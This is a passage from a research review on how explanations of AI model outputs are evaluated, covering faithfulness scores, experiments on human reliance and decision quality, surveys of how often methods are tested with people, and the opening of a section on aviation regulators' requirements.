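| Written explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
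|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues have only limited evidence for their conclusion that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The correct explanation produced a statistically significant increase in confidence, the placebo's effect fell just short of significance, and the experiment found no reliable difference between the two. A larger study might well find a difference.

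The task is also not quite simulation, because the judges predict how wrong the forecast is rather than the forecast itself. Another of their experiments is closer to simulation. They changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Accuracy was 53.3% with SHAP values alone and 57.9% when the judges also had the written explanation. The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with slight harm or a considerable benefit. In both experiments the written text mostly repeated SHAP values that the judges could already see, so the results provide little evidence about how useful the text would be on its own.

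The clearest effect of the written explanation was to make the judges less likely to notice an unreliable forecast. When the researchers corrupted the inputs to make the forecast unreliable, the judges noticed in 30% of cases without the explanation and 15% with it. The explanations described the corrupted numbers as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't establish how people would react, since the judges were language models.

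### How a false explanation can improve predictions

Mayne and colleagues describe an explanation with an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful, which is reasonable if faithfulness means only that the explanation leads to correct predictions on the cases tested. A score of 1 doesn't show that the explanation is a true account of how the model reached its answer, because NSG, like the other scores based only on inputs and outputs, can't distinguish between models that reach the same outputs by different internal steps.

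A false explanation can also score well on a model's outputs when the facts it names usually go together with the real cause. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone with missed payments and ignores everything else, but explains a refusal by the applicant's short-term contract. The tester picks 100 similar applications from the bank's files. In 80 of them, the applicant has both a short-term contract and missed payments, or neither. In the other 20, she has only one of the two. A predictor that believes the explanation gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong. If it would have got 65 right without the explanation, then

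$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.80 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.43$$

This is higher than the average for any of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, yet the explanation names the wrong cause. An applicant who acted on it and found a permanent job would still be refused. The tester could expose the error by changing only the contract, because the predictor would then wrongly expect an approval each time. Testers can use real records to measure how well someone will predict ordinary cases, but they can better identify which fact the model uses by artificially changing one fact without changing the others that usually occur with it.

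A perfectly accurate explanation can also make people's predictions worse, as the eight-feature apartment formula did. Poor predictions may therefore come from the reader, the format or the test, and they don't show that the explanation was false.

A prediction gain is good evidence that an explanation helped a particular predictor with a particular set of cases. To claim that it helped by revealing something about the model, a researcher also has to show that it improves predictions more than an equally fluent explanation from another model with no inside information, and that it still helps in cases where the likely causes of the behavior don't occur together. Mayne and colleagues made the first comparison and found an advantage of two to four points, using other language models as the predictors. None of these experiments measured that advantage with people.

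## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A loan officer who works with the bank's model sees its recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it, rather than predict it like the auditor in the prediction tests. An explanation might help her understand the model, make her trust it more, or lead her to better decisions, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, the people who could best predict the apartment-price model's outputs were no better at deciding when to follow them.

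Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish three outcomes that researchers often confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which develops over time. Reliance is the behaviour of following or overriding a recommendation. Decision quality is how often the final decision is right. An officer may follow a model she distrusts because she is in a hurry, or override a recommendation that looks wrong to her even though she generally trusts the model.

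### More acceptance, the same accuracy

Suppose the model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. One group of officers sees only the recommendations, and another group also sees explanations. The numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
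| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 78 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

There are only two possible decisions, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation decides correctly. The first group therefore makes 82 correct decisions (70 right recommendations accepted and 12 wrong ones rejected), and the second group also makes 82 (76 accepted and 6 rejected). A vendor could truthfully advertise that its explanations raised acceptance of the model's recommendations from 78% to 90%, but the bank's decisions would be no better. On balance, six applicants get a correct decision because the officers no longer override the model, and six others lose one because the officers no longer catch the model's mistake.

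Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so the simplest way to measure it is with two rates. With explanations, the officers accept 95% of correct recommendations instead of 87.5%, and reject 30% of wrong ones instead of 60%. Both rates are necessary because an officer who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

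Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these rates include cases in which the advice changed nothing. If an officer would have refused an applicant anyway, her agreement with the model doesn't show that she relied on it. They have people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed:

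$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals to switch to wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

The table doesn't include first decisions, so suppose that both groups initially decide correctly on 60 of the 80 applications that the model gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that nobody abandons a decision that the model agrees with. Without explanations, the officers switch to the right advice in 10 of 20 cases and resist the wrong advice in 12 of 15, so their relative AI reliance is 50% and their relative self-reliance is 80%. With explanations, they switch in 16 of 20 cases (80%) and resist in 6 of 15 (40%). These changes are larger than those in the simple rates because the relative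 measures exclude cases where the officer's first decision agreed with the model.

However, Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for a first decision may stick to it, and point out that many real jobs don't include an unaided first decision. Their own measure, $Q$, uses only the system's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the accuracy of the final decisions. Officers who accept 78 of the 100 recommendations could get from 58 to 98 decisions right, depending on which ones they accept. Officers who accept 90 could get from 70 to 90 right. $Q$ is how far up the possible range the actual number of right decisions lies. That number is 82 with or without explanations, which is 60% of the way up both ranges, so $Q$ is 0.6 in both cases.

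This should not reassure a bank that employs officers to catch the model's mistakes, because the officers now catch half as many. Schemmer and colleagues also offer a yes-or-no definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and the system together outperform each of them alone. In this example, the officers alone get 75 right, the model alone gets 80, and each group of officers gets 82 with the model, so both groups meet the definition.

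*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying these outcomes, which use conflicting names. If someone starts out wrong, receives correct advice and follows it, the three labels are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". The paper also reports little research on whether such measures are valid across different fields.

### Persuasion can look like help

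Whether more acceptance leads to better decisions depends on how accurate the system is. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are right, and explanations raise the acceptance of right recommendations by $a$ and of wrong ones by $b$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p \cdot a - (1-p) \cdot b$$

In the table, $a$ is 0.075 and $b$ is 0.30, and the two effects cancel when $p$ is 0.8. If the officers reacted the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, explanations would raise their correct decisions from about 86 to 92 in 100. With a model that was right 60% of the time, correct decisions would fall from about 77 to 69. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore make explanations look helpful even though people who see them catch only half as many of the system's mistakes.

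Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had mostly used AI systems much better at the task than their users. In one experiment, people detected 51.1% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone detected 87.0%. Another tested predictions of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, and the AI alone scored 0.81. In such cases, explanations may only bring people's decisions closer to those the AI would have made alone.

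Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, and people in a pilot study scored 85–87% and 67% without help. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do just by following the AI.

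On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which was also better than the AI scored alone. Highlighting the words that LIME marked as important gave 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations did not clearly improve on the confidence score in the other two tasks either. For the reviews, one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand to serve as an upper limit on the quality of explanations. Highlighting these phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions than the AI's own highlights.

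The small overall difference hid larger effects in both directions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes about books were ones that unaided people rarely made. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing several obvious mistakes.

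They also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve, since doubting the AI helps only when the AI is wrong.

Explanations can mislead experts too. According to Bansal and colleagues, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that explanations can lead data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. That evidence came from ratings of trust, whereas the experiment by Bansal and colleagues measured people's decisions.

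### A simplified task and a real decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experiments in which people predict an AI's answers lead to the same conclusions as experiments in which people use the AI. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer with either four photographs of meals it identified as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

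In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In the second, a different group judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people in this group whose answers counted, 65 received recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
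|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Chose this AI as the more trustworthy, after predicting it | 58% | 42% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Chose this AI as the more trustworthy, after deciding with it | 35% | 65% |

When people made their own decisions, they resisted the AI's mistakes much more often with the photographs than with the ingredient lists. The prediction experiment alone would have missed this, because it showed no difference in performance. But people trusted and preferred the AI with the ingredient lists, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

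Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when judging a meal. They got an unexpected hint of this when 11 people did the decision task in the laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them think harder, but 11 people are too few to settle the matter.

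This experiment also provides some evidence that explanations improve decisions overall. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The reported *p*-value for the improvement from 68% to 74% is 0.02, but the researchers seem to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and the group without explanations had only 19 people, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The researchers did repeat both experiments and get the same main results, which is reassuring. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which got 75% right.

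### When an explanation exposes a mistake

For one meal that the AI got wrong, the photograph showed churros with chocolate sauce, and the AI's "similar" meals were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. People can see that mismatch without knowing anything about nutrition. A list of ingredients can also reveal a mistake, for example if it includes avocados when the plate holds apples, but the reader has to read the list and compare it with the picture. People in the laboratory said the lists took more thought.

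This suggests that an explanation is most likely to improve decisions when checking it is easier than doing the task unaided. If the bank's model refuses an applicant because her payslip shows no employer, and the explanation quotes the line, the officer can check it against the payslip. If the explanation is that income contributed 20 points, the payslip contains nothing to compare with the 20. This would also explain why Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words helped so little, since a highlighted "refreshing" looks the same whether or not the AI has interpreted the sentence correctly. It remains a conjecture, because neither experiment varied how hard the explanation was to check while holding everything else constant.

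Showing examples is not enough to produce this benefit. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues to compare several kinds of explanation. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with feature-based explanations. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. People who saw examples were therefore more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Both ranges are wide, so the size of each effect is very uncertain.

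Schemmer and colleagues reported a more favourable result for feature attributions. They had 199 people judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a model. Half of the participants also saw LIME highlights. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlights and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points from the first answers among people with highlights and fell by 1.6 points among people without them.

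The researchers conclude that people did not simply accept more advice, because their self-reliance did not fall significantly. The experiment was too small to support this conclusion. Judging by the reported test statistic, the true change in self-reliance could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups either, at 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without. The model's advice was right on only half of the reviews chosen for the experiment, compared with 86% of reviews in general, and nobody had told the participants how accurate it was.

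In a newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding from the overall gain that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people accepted advice did not measurably differ between the two. Explanations had a modest benefit here without a measurable loss of oversight, which is a better result than the one in the officers' table.

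Part of the difficulty is that people who read long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their facts or logic, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The paper proposes offering supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, on the theory that this would correct unwarranted rejections while causing fewer unwarranted acceptances.

The content of an explanation can also lead people to override the system for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people overrode more recommendations when the explanation highlighted gendered features, and fewer when it highlighted only features relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at choosing which recommendations to override. An officer might reasonably object to a model that uses gender, but if the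 bank's explanations listed only income and missed payments, they would give her no reason to object even if the model discriminated. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

A bank can also change how its officers work instead of changing the explanation. In an experiment by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people decided best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Deciding first forced them to think about the case whenever they disagreed with the system. The two-step procedure used to measure relative AI reliance also asks people to decide before they see the recommendation, so it may improve the decisions it is supposed to measure.

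### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, so that different tasks could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

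Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The analysis compares experiments with different tasks, systems and participants, so benefits in some could cancel out harms in others. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they did not have enough studies to test this.

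Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. When people outperformed the AI, the combination was better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 81% on photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least helpful to the people who need them most, because those people are also the least able to notice that an explanation is wrong.

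The same researchers have since examined generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers and to extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. As before, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

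This is the broadest recent evidence that explanations help, but it does not show that they caused the improvement. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The improvement is also measured against people working alone, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept a very accurate system would count as a success. Alternatively, generative AI may write explanations with facts or arguments that people can use in their own work, which a chart of feature attributions rarely provides. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

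### What questionnaires measure

Decision experiments are expensive, and asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier. In a satisfaction questionnaire, people rate how helpful they found the system or its explanation. On a trust scale, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. These answers are useful because officers may not use a system they dislike. But they measure attitudes, which diverged from behaviour in several of the experiments above.

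In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people switched to correct advice more often when they saw highlights, but their average trust barely changed (4.40 out of 7 with highlights, 4.45 without). Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, tested explanations that a person had prepared and the AI adapted to its confidence. More participants found the AI's help useful with these explanations than when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better. The share who found the help useful rose from 57% to 70% for beer reviews, from 49% to 65% for book reviews and from 45% to 63% for logic questions.

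Ratings can still be related to behaviour. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice, but only about 7% of the variation in using the explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower reliance ratings. A bank could use such a scale to estimate roughly which officers accept the most recommendations, but not whether they are right to accept them.

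Many researchers write their own questions and never check what the answers measure. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) show how much work a proper check takes. Their scale measures how well people feel they can predict a system. They started with 60 statements, had six experts rate them for relevance and clarity, and used written interviews to ask 25 people how they understood them. They then tested the remaining 12 statements on 200 people and kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

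In that test, an invented system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers made it more or less predictable by changing how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. The ratings differed between these versions, as they should if the scale measures a feeling of predictability. Ratings of the six statements also agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. This means that the statements measure the same thing, but it does not show what that thing is, so the comparison between versions is more important evidence.

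Schuff and colleagues then used the scale with a real, very simple text classifier, which adds up scores for positive and negative words. Another 200 people studied 20 of its decisions and predicted new ones. Some saw the importance of each word as a heat map, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. People felt better able to predict the system with heat maps than with bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on their predictions. Similarly, a meta-analysis by Haag, which the researchers cite, found no significant difference between types of explanation in how well people performed with AI support.

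The correlation between people's ratings of how predictable the classifier was and the number of predictions they got right was 0.05, which is practically zero. In a more flexible statistical model, which allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, people who gave higher ratings made moderately better predictions, and people who trusted the system more made worse ones. Schuff and colleagues conclude that their scale predicts performance, but when they tried to predict ratings from performance, the link was not significant. A bank that has only the ratings can make little use of a relationship that appears only after several adjustments and in one direction.

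The researchers also gave some participants a version of the classifier with random noise added to its word scores. They made significantly fewer correct predictions but rated the system as no less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the system, which they could not do with the coloured shapes. Loan officers also have strong opinions about who should get a loan, so they may be just as slow to notice that the bank's model has become erratic.

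## What reviews and surveys say about how explanations are tested

Most papers that propose an explanation method do not report any experiment with people. Several reviews have counted the papers that do, and their figures range from none to about a third.

### Counting the tests

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers from 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects, they had 361 left, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method.

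Of those 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples in which the explanation looked reasonable. A vendor who shows a bank three sensible-looking explanations of refusals is offering the same kind of evidence. The vendor may have picked the best three, and even a fair selection would only show that the explanations are plausible.

Another 58% of the papers computed a score of some kind, and 22% ran a user study (some did both). Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of the 312 papers. Over the period, fewer papers relied on examples alone and slightly more computed scores, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

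Fewer than 58% of the reviewed papers tested faithfulness. Of the roughly 180 papers that computed a score, 73 measured only one property of the explanation, often coherence, the review's word for plausibility.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people read each of these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 54% of those 237 and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

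The 0.7% is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The filter looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "evaluation", but not before "study", so it could miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true figure would be only 7%. But if Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% applied to all 18,254 papers, about 4,000 would include a user study, over 30 times as many as Suh and colleagues counted.

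Of the papers that passed the filter, 109 did not test anything with people. In some, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. In others, they compared the method's explanations with labels written by people, or used data from people to train the method. Not all 109 papers contained a promise of a user test, since a paper about training a model on human feedback would also pass the filter.

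Suh and colleagues also found weaknesses in the 128 papers that did involve people. Thirteen did not report how many took part. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. The experiments on prediction and decisions described above are much better than this, so they are not typical of user studies in the field.

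A third count covers recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reviewed papers that claimed to make such systems explainable. Its 2025 report, *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, distinguishes tests of correctness, which check whether researchers built the system to their own specifications, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. CSET found that researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness. According to Werner's (2025) news article about the report, *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, 88% of the papers used case studies, 63% compared systems, 19% used surveys and 4% tested the system in operation.

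### Why the counts differ

Suh and colleagues also cite two smaller reviews, which give the lowest and highest figures:

| Review | Papers counted | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from one database | At least 0.7% |
| CSET | Papers on recommendation systems | 19% (surveys), 4% (tests in operation) |
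| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers from 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | 32% |

Much of the variation comes from which papers the reviewers counted. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method and had passed review at a selective conference. Suh and colleagues' search would also bring in a paper that only applied SHAP to a new set of medical records, whose authors had less reason to test SHAP with people. But none of the 12 conferences is devoted to human-computer interaction, a field where researchers often run experiments with people. And a search of titles misses papers such as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, whose title contains none of the three search terms.

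The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as an evaluation. CSET lists the case study as one of five approaches to evaluation, whereas Nauta and colleagues would probably class many case studies as anecdotal evidence, so the same paper could count as evaluated in one review and practically untested in the other. Suh and colleagues gave a paper full credit for any experiment with people, so asking three colleagues a yes-or-no question counted as much as running a controlled trial.

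All these reviews count papers rather than methods, and other researchers may test a method after its inventors publish it. Hase and Bansal, for example, tested LIME and anchors on students years after those methods were published. A low count shows that inventors seldom test their own methods on people before publishing, but it doesn't show how many methods are still untested.

### Many scores, few pass marks

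Dembinsky and colleagues counted the available tests instead of the papers that use them. Their review covers only scores that researchers can compute without human participants. They examined 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new score or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 scores, which they sorted into 41 groups by method and purpose.

Half of the 41 groups concern faithfulness at least in part. The largest group, with 119 papers, contains tests that compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer. It includes both known-answer tests and comparisons with passages that people have marked as important, although these comparisons mainly measure plausibility. The next largest group, with 75 papers, contains perturbation tests. Eight groups contain only one paper each.

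Only two groups had documented use on natural-language explanations, although researchers had been testing language models' explanations of their own answers since at least 2023. Dembinsky and colleagues found most of their papers by following the references in earlier surveys of explainable AI, so they could easily have missed tests that those surveys did not cite.

Few of the scores come with a threshold for a good explanation. If a vendor reports a comprehensiveness of 0.21, for example, the bank cannot tell whether that is high. LIME's similar score on FEVER could be interpreted only because a random ordering of the words scored far lower. When no threshold exists, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing the explanation with a random or very simple one. This can show that the explanation is better than the baseline, but the bank would still have to decide how much better it must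 be for a letter to a refused applicant.

Some researchers combine several scores into one. There is no agreement on how to weight the scores, and a high score for brevity could hide a low one for faithfulness, so combining them may not make a pass mark easier to set. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn against scoring an explanation on something its method was designed to maximise. Many methods for producing counterfactuals search for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so a small change is poor evidence that the counterfactual is good.

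### One word for several properties

Researchers could compare results across studies more easily if they used the same words for the same properties. For example, a method might give nearly identical explanations to two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 a year. Nauta and colleagues call this property continuity, others call it stability or robustness, and Yeh and colleagues measured its absence as sensitivity. Someone who searched only for "stability" would miss many of the relevant results.

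It is easier to overlook cases where one word has several meanings:

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning (Dembinsky and colleagues) | A simpler model, offered as the explanation, gives the same outputs as the original (a test listed by Nauta and colleagues) |
| Completeness | The explanation covers everything the model does (Nauta and colleagues) | The attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline (Bilodeau and colleagues) |
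| Consistency | Repeating the method on the same input gives the same explanation (Dembinsky and colleagues) | Different models trained on the same data get similar explanations (several earlier frameworks) |
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model (Nauta and colleagues) | Researchers built the system to their own specifications (CSET) |

The two meanings of fidelity can give opposite results for the same explanation. In the earlier example, a rule based on short-term contracts matched 80 of 100 decisions by a model that looked only at missed payments. A vendor could report 80% fidelity in the second sense, but the rule is wrong in the first sense because the model didn't use contract type. A reviewer who averaged "fidelity" across studies would be mixing the two meanings.

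In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues judged that a keyword search would miss most scores, partly because the field has no shared vocabulary, so they used their database search mainly to find earlier surveys. Only six of the 673 articles it returned ended up among the 362. They found 317 by following references and the other 39 through less formal searches.

The philosopher Timo Speith made a similar count for a spring 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. According to the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), his preliminary results from 160 publications included nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of which were synonyms or overlapped. He also pointed out that studies of "understanding" may measure whether people understand the explanation, the output or the model.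 For example, an applicant can understand that her income "contributed 20 points" without being able to predict anything the model will do.

### What experts say when asked

At the same seminar, Simone Stumpf, one of the organisers, gave a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" (XAI means explainable AI). She went back to the field's aims as of 2016, which were to explain a decision and its reasoning, increase people's understanding of the system, and help users without AI expertise trust it appropriately. Two of these aims concern changes in people, but researchers mostly measure properties of the explanation, and many never involve people. She called for consistent measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance.

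The seminar's participants suggested measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do, then comparing the two. Schuff and colleagues found with their text classifier that these can differ widely. Another speaker, Nava Tintarev, noted that researchers have replicated few studies in the field, so even a well-designed experiment with people is often the only evidence for its result.

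Nauta and colleagues collect several reasons from earlier work for not testing every method on people. One is that people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may underrate a method that is more faithful to a complicated model. Another is that testing a design on users too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Suh and colleagues reply that an explanation is like a signal, and nobody can claim it worked without checking that someone received and understood it.

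Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match their claims to their tests. If researchers do this, the two sides disagree less than it seems, because a user study would add little to a paper that claims only faithfulness. But the reviews mostly count tests without recording the claims each test was meant to support, so it is impossible to tell from them how many papers claim more than they tested. Suh and colleagues come closest to recording both, but they identified claims about people by searching for phrases.

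People who might have to use such tests at work are doubtful too. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI or certification between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Almost all said that explainability cannot truly be measured and never will be, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. Yet many also called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, because companies would otherwise not know how to comply with the law.

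The experts were more positive about explanations as a tool for developers. Several had used them to find errors or bias in a model, or to check during development that it was working sensibly. Eight of the 15 expected explanations to have a medium impact on certification, six expected low or low-to-medium, and one expected medium-to-high. Two experts raised a problem with using explanations as evidence. Certifiers normally check that a manufacturer's documents meet the standard and assume that the documents are true, but an explanation method can produce a false account without anyone intending to deceive.

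These interviews show what some well-informed people thought in early 2024, but not how common those views were. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The researchers argue that more interviews would have added little because opinions had converged, but people in the same professional network may agree more than the field as a whole.

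### Testing inside companies

A count of papers leaves out unpublished tests. CSET says it studied research papers partly because information on how AI developers evaluate their systems is not always public. The results that developers do publish often appear outside journals and conferences. OpenAI's measurements of how well a monitor can read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, for example, appeared in a system card, which a search of conference titles would not find.

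The interviews by Fresz and colleagues give a rare view of practice inside companies, and they do not suggest that companies do much unpublished testing. Most of the experts' organisations did not use explanation methods as a standard part of development, partly because clients saw too little value in them to pay for the work. Developers often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although the experts knew it had been criticised. Projects failed because the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time to study them. Three experts complained that academic research seldom considers how much time and effort an explanation requires, and said that specialists usually want one only for particular cases.

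A position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues claims more broadly that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them. A count of published tests can neither confirm nor refute this, because companies may not publish their results. A bank that tried an explanation tool on its loan officers would have little reason to publish the result if the tool proved useless, and might prefer to keep the advantage to itself if it proved valuable.

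## What regulators and certifiers ask for, and how it could be measured

A company can keep its own tests of explanations private until it needs a regulator's approval. The regulator then has to decide what the company must achieve and what evidence will show that it has. Aviation authorities call an accepted way of showing this a means of compliance. They have had one for aircraft wings for decades. The manufacturer calculates the largest load the wing should meet in service, then shows that the structure can carry 1.5 times that load for three seconds. Regulators have also written many requirements for AI explanations, but a poor explanation would clearly fail few of them.

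### EASA's nineteen objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out some of the most detailed requirements in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper is advance guidance for companies that want approval to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance and other parts of aviation. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

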